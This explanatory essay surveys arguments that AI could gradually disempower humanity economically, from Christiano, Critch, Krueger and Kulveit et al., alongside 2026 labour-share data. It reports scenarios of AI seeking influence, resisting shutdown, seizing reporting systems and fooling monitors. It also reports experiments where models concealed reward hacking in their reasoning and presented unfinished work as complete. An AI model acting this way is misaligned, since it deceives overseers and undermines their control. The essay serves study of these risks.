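# Early accounts of AI economies escaping human control: Christiano's "What failure looks like" and Critch's production web

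## The 2025 argument about losing control of the economy, and the three texts before it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues at length that people could lose control of the economy without the machine rebellion found in most accounts of AI catastrophe. Companies would give work to AI because it costs less, then let it make decisions because it decides faster. After enough such steps, people would have little say over what the economy produces and little to sell to earn a living. The paper extends this argument to culture and the state. Three earlier texts, from 2019, 2020 and 2021, had already described much of the economic part.

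### Basic ideas

An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what the person or organisation it works for wants, even if it fails through ignorance or clumsiness. Intent alignment is difficult to achieve partly because developers train AI on quantities they can measure, and much of what people want is hard to measure. Developers then use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as reported crime for actual crime. A police force can cut reported crime by making crimes harder to report, and an AI system that strongly optimises for fewer reported crimes may do the same.

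Competition pushes firms to automate regardless of what their managers prefer. If one firm cuts its costs with AI, its rivals must do the same or lose customers. This pressure arises in a multipolar world, where many AI systems and their owners hold power, and would not affect a single owner with no rivals.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts months or less. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, so it fits a slow takeoff most easily.

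Labour's share of income is the part of a country's income paid to people for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of companies, land and machines. The share matters here because most people get their spending power from a job.

### The three earlier texts

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* on the web forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. Its first part describes a slow decline as machine learning gets better at pursuing what people can measure, and its second describes later, sudden breakdowns caused by patterns within AI systems that expand their own influence. The second part comes closer to a revolt than anything in the 2025 argument.

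In 2020 Andrew Critch, a mathematician, and David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, published a long report known as ARCHES. It sorts research on existential safety partly by how many people delegate work and how many AI systems receive it. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others.

On 31 March 2021 Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction though no single person or machine is the cause. The best known story describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and need nothing from people.

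### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than the definition above. They consider an economy or a government aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They do not claim that present institutions do this fully or justly.

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, whose results they broadly want. Nothing inherent in the systems guarantees this.
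2. Two things keep the results acceptable: deliberate human action, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If that reliance shrinks, both kinds of influence shrink with it, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do and push the outcomes further off.
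5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the rest. Money can buy policy, for instance, and policy can bring in more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people would probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At the extreme they could not keep themselves alive. The authors class this as an existential catastrophe.

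The second claim distinguishes explicit from implicit control. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer a system, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company, buying from a better one or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. They have implicit control because the system cannot run without them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even the worst regimes of the past needed people to run them, which gave those people some influence and limited how badly a regime could fail them and survive.

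The explicit kind also depends on the implicit kind. A strike works only if the employer cannot replace the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money the company wants. If AI could do the strikers' jobs, workers might keep the legal right to strike but gain very little from using it.

### From cheaper labour to disempowerment

The economic part of the argument starts from two figures. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share has, according to the paper, stayed at around 60% for over a century. People therefore supply much of the work and most of the demand. The paper gives the example of a cup of coffee, which exists because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas found it worthwhile to produce. The customer can pay for it because they also do paid work.

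Earlier machines left this circle intact because they took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI may do both kinds of task, which would leave displaced workers with no better job to move up to. Their argument depends heavily on this premise, because if people always do some of the valuable work, labour's share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero.

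Four incentives would drive the change. The most familiar is competition. Once AI makes investment and purchasing decisions better and faster than people, a firm that insists on human review of each decision will lose to a firm that lets AI decide. The second is scalability, since a human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it without rest. The third is gaps in governance. Employers of people must respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while AI labour carries few comparable costs. The fourth is what the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, which can begin before AI is any good at the job. People who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, and firms stop paying for the training, so skilled workers become scarcer and the case for AI grows.

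"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that as AI does more of the work, less money flows to workers. Workers are also consumers, so they lose power to shape production through what they buy, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. People also hand over economic decisions, as firms let AI choose whom to hire, where to invest and which supplier to use, and shoppers let it recommend what to buy. The paper cites Christiano's 2019 post for the claim that AI labour will probably be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee. It also cites a 2016 piece by the blogger Scott Alexander, which predates all three texts above, for the possibility that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

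Wages need not fall steadily as automation proceeds. In the paper's simplified model, based on simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise early on and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. Rising wages would then be weak evidence against the argument, which is also harder to test because the harmless and harmful futures would look alike for some years.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps much better off than now, and live on investments, government transfers or a universal basic income. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, and AI systems command a growing part of the economy's resources. GDP grows quickly, but more and more of it consists of activity such as vast computing centres running calculations that no person understands and that serve no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues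 count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living drops, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Readers who care mainly about living standards may disagree, and the economic argument alone gives them little reason to agree.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. AI operations could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable. If human customers account for a tiny part of demand, firms may also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive, while entertainment and other products of cheap computation stay plentiful. People might also lose any part in economic decisions as markets become too fast for them to follow or regulate. The authors compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed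 by a system they neither understand nor influence.

### Labour's share in 2026

The figure of 60% no longer describes the United States. It comes from a long-run academic dataset, Penn World Table's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, whose current edition gives 62.8% for 1950, 64.0% for 2001, 58.6% for 2010 and 56.8% for 2023. The 2023 figure is the latest and the lowest. Since 2009 the share has passed 60% only in 2020, so the paper's description of it as "remarkably stable" was already generous when it was written.

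Newer figures come from measures that count different things, so each is comparable only with its own past values. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau's index of the same share, *Nonfarm Business Sector: Labor Share for All Workers*, fell again in the third quarter, from 94.4 to 93.7 (2017 = 100). Commerce Department data show a similar slide in employees' pay and benefits, to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the first year that this share is below half since records began in 1929.

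The decline fits the argument, but its cause is much less clear. About three quarters of the fall in the Penn World Table series between 2001 and 2023 had happened by 2010, long before firms could hand office work to a language model. In August, GDN Online's report on the second-quarter figures listed weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the decades-long decline. Brian Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, attributed the decline partly to AI adoption. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that he saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, along with signs that AI may be replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

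The bureau's other numbers support Barr's caution. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, nonfarm business output rose 2.5% and hours worked rose 0.2%, while hourly pay after inflation slipped 0.1%. Workers therefore received a smaller share of what was produced. If AI were replacing labour across the economy, one would expect hours to fall as well.

Demand has not followed labour's share down either. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* series shows consumer spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 68% of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion. That is close to the 70% that Kulveit and colleagues started from. Households also spend dividends, pensions and benefits, so consumption's share of GDP can diverge from labour's share for a long time. If the 2026 figures resemble either of the paper's two outcomes, they resemble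 an early and mild form of the relative one, and most of the resemblance may have little to do with AI.

### Why the state and culture may not come to the rescue

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a democracy taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, this would move the problem rather than solve it. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI companies supported the population, the government would no longer depend on its citizens' earnings, but they would depend on its payments. Historically, the need for taxes gave rulers a reason to grant representation, and that reason would be gone. The closest real example they give is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and answers less to its people. Such states still staff their ministries and armies with people, so they show what happens when one tie between a government and its people weakens, but not what happens when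 all of them do.

Governments also have their own reasons to automate. Police and soldiers can refuse an order or let a regime fall, and an AI security force might do neither. Countries also compete with each other, and a state that keeps people in every post may fall behind one that replaces some of them with AI.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs spread through people, and those that badly harmed their communities tended to disappear when those communities were outcompeted. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on much of a society's culture, a harmful ideology could spread without needing a healthy human population to carry it. The state could regulate what AI produces, but that would give it great power over what citizens hear and believe.

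Harmful influence spreads between the economy, culture and the state as easily as good influence does. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to win favorable policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would have the same means and a similar motive. People can lose influence without any conspiracy, because firms' desire for profit, states' desire for an edge over other states, and some people's desire for the company of an AI partner each shift a little more influence away from people.

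Kulveit and colleagues propose work on measuring the loss of human influence, limiting how much influence AI accumulates, strengthening human control and aligning whole societal systems, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because each system could follow its instructions while the economy, culture and state drift away from human interests.

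## Christiano, 2019: AI that pursues what can be measured

The first part of *What failure looks like* comes closest to the 2025 argument. It starts with the example of a voter named Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and repeat the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice has no such test, because the answer depends on whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, which may take years to find out. Christiano thinks this person can't rely on trial and error. They have to understand what makes a choice good, and can use data only to improve that understanding.

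Many goals have a measurable stand-in that is easier to achieve. It is easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to increase wealth on paper than to increase real control over resources.

### How measurable goals win

Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than a person could, and it needs a score to guide the search. Replying to a reader, Christiano described most of the field as trying many things and doing more of what works, or doing whatever a model predicts will work. At present, what people want for the future, and how they reason about it, strongly affects what happens. He expects that influence to shrink as AI gets better at reasoning towards measurable targets. In his account, companies and governments will try to direct AI with proxies, and the proxies will stop matching the goals they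 were chosen to measure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general reason. Let M be the proxy and V the thing people want. Even if M and V rise and fall together in past data, the policy with the highest expected M may not be the one with the highest expected V. Suppose a police force can add patrols, which cuts both crimes and crime reports by 10%, or lengthen the reporting form so that half of victims give up, which halves reports without reducing crime. If police forces have only added patrols in the past, reports will have tracked crime perfectly, but a system that searches every option for the fewest reports will still choose the longer form.

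### The police, from start to end

Christiano sketches four cases. Companies maximise profit until most of it comes from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers only convince them that they have. Legislators pass laws that appear to solve problems. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. The police case is the easiest to follow because its early stages have already happened without AI.

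CompStat, a management system that US police departments use, tracks crime and police activity, and the figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, writes that US cities at first became much safer under it. But officers also left crimes out of the figures or misreported them, and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to look busy. One year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%. The tampering was discovered partly because people could find out what others had done.

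Now suppose AI runs the force. It finds more ways to improve the figures than officers did, including hiding its own failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. At first, when officials notice a trick, they ban it and add a better measure, such as a survey of victims. But each repair requires someone to understand what the system did, and as the system grows more complex, nobody does. The city therefore has AI design the repairs too. That AI also learns by trial and error and needs its own score, perhaps the number of scandals over several years, so the same problem arises again.

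In the last stage, the systems work against attempts to fix the problem. Clarke explains that if switching them off would lower the reported sense of security, a system that maximises that measure has a reason to resist being switched off.

### Why there may be no moment of recognition

Most official figures improve throughout because AI is optimising them, and for a while people really do get richer. The harm resembles ordinary corporate lobbying, or managers who serve themselves instead of their shareholders. Christiano expects legitimate disagreement about whether the AI systems' goals are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The public may sense that something is wrong and demand reform without knowing what to reform.

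Christiano thinks a state that saw the danger and restricted AI would quickly fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, and would also look worse, because appearing prosperous is one of the goals that AI pursues elsewhere. He gives little argument for this. It would happen only if AI that serves people badly is still very good at producing goods and weapons, and if states fail to agree on joint limits.

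### Influence-seeking systems

Part II explains how this world could end abruptly. Training tries out huge numbers of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance would lead to wider use. Training might therefore keep it. Such systems would behave until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures, and people would not regain control. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would police one another. Wei Dai replied that some might gain more from a catastrophe than from obeying the rules, and pointed to the Chinese commanders who became warlords. Christiano did not know how often training would produce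 influence-seeking systems. Most arguments about this have been qualitative, though Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

### How likely and how fast

The post describes what happens if people fail at intent alignment, though it reads like a forecast. Christiano wrote in the comments that in his median outcome they succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. In December 2021 he told the AI safety podcast AXRP that the risk of failure made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%.

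The slow phase might also be short. Christiano expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive shortly before an enormous acceleration in technology, and guessed that about a year might pass between things going badly wrong and an outright robot takeover. He called Part I misleading in this respect, especially its closing image of human values surviving as one force among many while humanity spreads through the stars. He focused on the slow phase because it held the last moments when people could have changed the outcome. The 2025 argument depends more on a long slow phase, since it works through careers, tax systems and customs, which usually take years to change.

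### Objections and replies

The researcher Carl Shulman thought the post understated the role of force. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by the time AI took control, so the AI would also control the means of violence, yet a Vox article had described humans as merely becoming irrelevant. Christiano agreed that he had described the end state badly and that robot armies matter in Part II. He disagreed about Part I, because he thought developers could probably train AI to avoid visibly killing people, and video of the machines' actions would still look fine when people lost control.

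Shulman also doubted that a half-aligned world could last. If AI is fairly well aligned, he argued, people will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media feeds. If they have already lost the power to undo such harms, they will go on to lose nearly everything. A commenter, SoerenMind, replied that half-aligned systems might also aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People could trust only the answers they could check, and if they could check them, supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway. Shulman's point is more a reason to think Part I would be shorter than a reason to reject it, and Christiano already granted much of it with his guess of about a year.

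Tobias Baumann, another commenter, asked why AI should make an old problem worse, since organisations have always chased what they can measure and a more general intelligence ought to manage vaguer goals. Christiano answered that he was describing the most likely failure, not a necessary feature of AI, and that overcoming it would in some sense mean solving alignment. Jan Kulveit, later the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that human values might be built from easily measured goals plus a complex picture of the world. Proxies could then capture those values, which he saw as a reason for "careful optimism", though he said he didn't know whether the idea was true.

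The history of computing gives another reason for doubt. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented a fast method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to common sense. People usually find the limits of a new tool this way and do little harm. But Dantzig could ignore the answer, whereas Part I assumes AI that acts on its own and runs most of the economy, and the AI's mistakes would be harder to spot than the ones in his diet plans.

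Critics have also pointed out that machine learning was already widespread by 2019 with little sign of the failure Part I describes. Defenders cite biased algorithms and social media feeds that maximise clicks as early signs. Critics also object that measurability was only one of machine learning's limits, since it needed huge datasets and was poor at working out causes. Defenders have a better answer to this objection. More capable AI may well need less data and understand causes better, but capability alone does not give developers a way to score what they cannot measure.

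Clarke asked what would make the loss permanent, since people can reverse a bad trend if they keep the power to do so. He listed five obstacles:

- Competition punishes anyone who gives up AI alone.
- Influential people who profit from AI oppose limits on it.
- People disagree in good faith about whether there is a problem.
- Society comes to depend on AI and loses the skills to replace it.
- The AI systems themselves resist.

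Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. Individual Māori tribes gained by selling land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Collectively, the Māori lost control of the country. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of it for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and they later turned to confiscation and war. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, called this a surprisingly good fit, and expected dependence on AI and resistance by AI to matter most. But the British had their own aims from the start, so the case is better evidence of how a weaker party loses power than of how proxies go wrong.

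Clarke left open how bad the permanent state would be. In his account, it could be anything from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, where people lead fairly worthwhile lives but don't use all the resources they might have had.

### The 2021 story

The kind of failure described in Part I could happen even if people were careful. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), society handles AI more competently than he expects but still fails, because alignment is harder than he expects.

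In this scenario, AI runs factories, investments and defence, and people can no longer evaluate its plans, so they judge it by results. Early on, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from the city look good. People fix these problems by penalising advisers when fraud comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing.

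Eventually machines build the sensors, carry the data and inspect the factories. People can train new safeguards only against measures they already have, and anticipating a new kind of deception takes human thought, which is by then far too slow. People still have AI watchdogs but can't tell real warnings from false ones. In the end the machines seize the whole reporting system, and every report is perfect even though the people are dead or powerless.

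The story gives a fuller reason why repairs would eventually stop working, and it ends much worse than Part I. Christiano considered it pessimistic, putting it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of alignment difficulty, social competence and outcome. It takes place over roughly three years, and he thought a much slower takeoff would be significantly less scary, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

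### Measured and real results in 2026

The clearest recent experiment is a small training run, separate from any production model, described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In this run, training also put pressure on the written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning out of view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop. Anyone who measured hacking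 by reading the reasoning would have thought it had fallen by more than half.

Better measurement can also work, as Christiano said it would at first. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports tests of AI agents designing parts in engineering software. When agents could declare a part finished without seeing measurements of its final shape, 22 of 120 such claims (18.3%) were wrong. In two set-ups that required the measurements, 5 of 126 and 4 of 89 were wrong, or about 4%. The researchers found the same loophole in the first version of their own test. Machine parts are about the most favourable case for measurement, since their dimensions are exactly what the customer wants and a program can check them.

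Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes one safety researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two Anthropic models since replaced by newer ones. The models did worse on large tasks that were difficult to check, where they skipped tricky parts and presented the work as complete. Their output seemed to be improving faster in appearance than in quality. A second AI could review simple work well, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled it, occasionally even when its instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so the reviewer's scores could be a poor measure of real progress. Part I describes a similar problem on a larger scale, in which people rely on AI to fix what has gone wrong and the fixes have the same flaw.

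It is also one person's account of unusually demanding use. The researcher gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it would very likely persist on work where human experts often disagree.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap at a larger scale as well. In their research, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Coding activity is evidently a poor proxy for finished software. But the gap need not come from AI gaming a measure, because people may still have to review the code and decide what to release.

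In all of these cases, somebody had a better measure that showed the first one was flawed. The scenario in Part I requires such better measures to become unavailable across a whole society, and evidence about single systems cannot show whether that would happen.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, has modelled part of the question, whether people keep control of the AI that builds more AI. The model divides this AI labour into a cooperative pool, which makes the next systems easier to oversee and correct, and an uncooperative pool, which makes this harder. It assumes both pools reproduce themselves equally well, but cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, and overseers catch and fix only some of the misbehaviour.

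On EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, above the 10% threshold that the group set, somewhat arbitrarily, for high risk. Halving accidents would bring the share just under 10%, as would making detection and repair three to six times as effective. In the model, people usually lose control gradually, with no single handover, as in Part I. But visible misbehaviour tends to rise along with hidden misbehaviour, so people would often get a warning, though an unreliable one. The 25% figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which EleutherAI says is not true today, and it leaves out the rest of the economy.

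### Bad proxies and unneeded people

Christiano and Kulveit et al. describe similar outcomes with different causes. In Christiano's Part I, people lose control because AI pursues bad proxies very effectively, while in the 2025 argument by Kulveit et al., they lose it because companies and governments no longer need them. Either could happen without the other. For example, CompStat distorted New York's crime figures while the city still needed all its officers. A state could also measure its citizens' welfare perfectly and still neglect it once it no longer needed their taxes and service.

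Labour's falling share of income is therefore weak evidence for Part I, and the Google result is weak evidence for the 2025 argument. AI that reliably did what its users wanted, including things they could not measure, would remove the cause of the failure Christiano describes. It might not remove the cause in the 2025 argument, since many users would want AI to replace people. Clarke worried in 2020 that Part I might happen even if intent alignment were solved, but he left the question for later.

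The two drivers could also strengthen each other. New York's officers had done the police work themselves, so they could tell interviewers that crime had fallen by 40% and not 80%. If a police force had no human officers, interviewers would have nobody to ask.

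## Critch and Krueger's 2020 report and Critch's 2021 production web

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treated an economy that stops needing people as a possible route to human extinction, an idea that plays little part in Christiano's account. They limited themselves to extinction because people can largely agree on what it is, and they examined 29 research directions that might help prevent it. ARCHES outlines part of the economic argument that Krueger and his co-authors made in 2025.

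### Prepotent AI and human fragility

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should.

The definition does not mention intelligence. A virus can kill an animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that replicated fast enough might overwhelm civilisation in the same way. Critch and Krueger also count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, whether or not its parts cooperate. An economy of automated firms could therefore be prepotent even if people could easily shut down any one of them.

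Prepotence alone doesn't imply extinction, so Critch and Krueger add what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need breathable air, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us. If no one tried to make it safe, a technology that transformed the planet unstoppably would therefore probably bring about one of those states, just as a randomly chosen planet would probably be uninhabitable.

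The comparison with a random planet fits an automated economy poorly. Such an economy would grow out of one that feeds and houses people, so it would start far from a random state. The argument therefore depends on changes adding up for a long time without being corrected. Critch and Krueger accept that careful, coordinated work would lower the risk, but they say nobody has a theory of how much would be enough.

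### Why one owner with one system becomes many

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and classify it by the number of people or institutions delegating, then the number of AI systems they delegate to. In single/single delegation, one person or institution hands work to one AI system. A company that runs a fleet of AI systems is single/multi, and several governments sharing one system would be multi/single. A market in which many firms use many systems is multi/multi.

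Most safety research before 2020 dealt with single/single delegation. According to Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis, that arrangement would not last long once it worked well. Outsiders would want a share of control over a powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also sell copies for profit, and other research groups would try to build their own once they saw it was possible.

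It is less clear whether many owners could then restrain themselves together. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a counterexample, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms sent US share prices tumbling. They make no prediction, but recommend working on multi/multi delegation before the world needs it.

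### Displacement and enfeeblement

ARCHES lists several social conditions that would make a catastrophe more likely, including the economic displacement of humans (risk type 2b). AI gradually replaces workers until machines do most of the trading and consuming, which Critch and Krueger consider bleak but not yet a threat to survival. It becomes one if autonomous corporations outcompete every human institution. Idealists might found the first such corporations to make finance more transparent or supply chains more efficient. Once these corporations also run mines, oil wells and forests, they may be able to sustain and expand an economy with no people in it. People would then have nothing to trade, and so no leverage over what the corporations do.

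At that point the machine economy as a whole is prepotent. The Human Fragility Argument then implies that the corporations' waste or use of resources will make the Earth unsurvivable for humans, unless the corporations coordinate to provide something like welfare and environmental protection to people who contribute nothing to them. Because nobody planned this economy, nobody took responsibility for making it safe. Critch and Krueger call for coordination mechanisms that keep people, and AI systems aligned with them, economically relevant.

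Risk type 2c, human enfeeblement, leads to extinction less directly. If machines do most of the work, people may become physically and mentally weaker, and then mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy and similar abilities so that any decline is noticed. The 2025 argument includes a milder version of this risk, in which workers lose skills because they stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, though they could still learn those skills.

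### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents economic displacement as a story with several versions. Version 1a begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also manage their staff and even resolve conflicts. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, some replace their chief executives with it, and those that hold back fall behind.

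The most automated firms negotiate faster and handle more deals, and they begin to trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities link up with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms form a closed loop that can supply everything they need. One firm develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their workers, giving them very generous retirement packages.

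Human-run banks are too slow for this economy, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. The firms also sell people plenty of goods at very low prices, and because antitrust policy is based mainly on whether consumers are worse off, it is almost impossible to bring a legal case against them. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

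By the time everyone knows the answer, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so the firms no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air, until humanity dies out.

### Three variations with the same ending

In version 1b, companies automate engineering before management. A coding assistant replaces engineers and sometimes chief technology officers, and companies then use it to build software that negotiates deals. Software that decides what to build next comes later.

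Banks and regulators resist more in 1c. Some banks automate themselves and keep the web's business. Regulators demand detailed reports on how the firms spend their money and how this will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

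Events move much faster in version 1d. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to build automated organisations that broker deals for a cut of the profits. Five of these organisations exist after 30 days and dozens after 60. By day 150 they do business with almost every major company, partly because some of them run anonymous news sites that leak damaging but true information. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and the public is delighted.

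Early in the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories, each of which produces five more every day until its resources run out. If none ran out of resources, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days. Critch takes no position on how fast these events could really happen.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production no matter who provides it. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. A group walking to a restaurant is a simple example. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind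 than by persuading that friend alone.

Critch thinks a robust process usually has a control loop, meaning a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. In the group of walkers, the loop is the wish to stay together. In the production web, it is competitive pressure, which shifts business from firms that keep slower human managers to firms that don't. Someone who identified this loop could predict that automation would spread, even without knowing whether managers or engineers would be replaced first.

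The same idea applies outside the economy. Critch describes two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if their sensors detect an attack, until a sensor malfunctions and everyone dies. The result is much the same whether a computer launches the weapons or a human officer launches them on the computer's advice, because both versions rely on deterring a threat with a threat.

Critch therefore sees two kinds of remedy. One changes the agents, for example by giving every AI system and company a strong preference against marginalising people. The other changes the process, by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but admits that somebody still has to work out what level is tolerable. He also thinks a RAAP can be good, and endorses a proposal for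 companies to compete at regulating AI well.

The four stories illustrate the concept, but they can't show that the real process is robust, because Critch gave them all the same ending. Competition gives firms a reason to automate and to prefer fast partners, but it doesn't explain why they would go on to ruin the air and water. Explaining that step requires something like the Human Fragility Argument.

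Critch later retold the story with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). This version is less certain about how the story ends. Humanity has to decide when and how to shut the web down physically. At best this brings decades of hardship and possibly famine, and at worst it brings war with the companies, or people die out before they can organise. Critch and Russell compare humanity's dependence on the web to that of certain ants on acacia trees. The ants feed on the trees until they can digest nothing else, so they have to protect them.

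### The ascended economy

Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier version of the idea. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces them one by one with algorithms and robots, and each replacement raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies, in an economy that keeps growing but serves nobody.

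Alexander doubted that this would happen. He could picture a steel company that wants only mining robots trading forever with a robot company that wants only steel. But he reasoned that the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so every chain should lead back to a human customer. He thought a closed loop could form only by accident, perhaps because each of a hundred layers of companies served the layer below it slightly badly. Two pricing algorithms had once accidentally pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million.

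*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), an economist's reply, adds that robots can't multiply out of control if people own the iron ore. This answers the steel example well as long as the owners refuse to sell and courts can enforce their refusal. But the owner of a single mine has a strong incentive to sell, and in Critch's story the firms' facilities are too well defended for anyone to enforce much against them.

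Critch and Russell also explain how a loop could form without an accident. Automated firms prefer to deal with other automated firms because those reply faster, so trade gradually shifts away from people even though no company intended to exclude them. This answers only part of Alexander's doubt, because the fast suppliers could still be serving a human customer many steps down the chain.

### Critch's 2024 version

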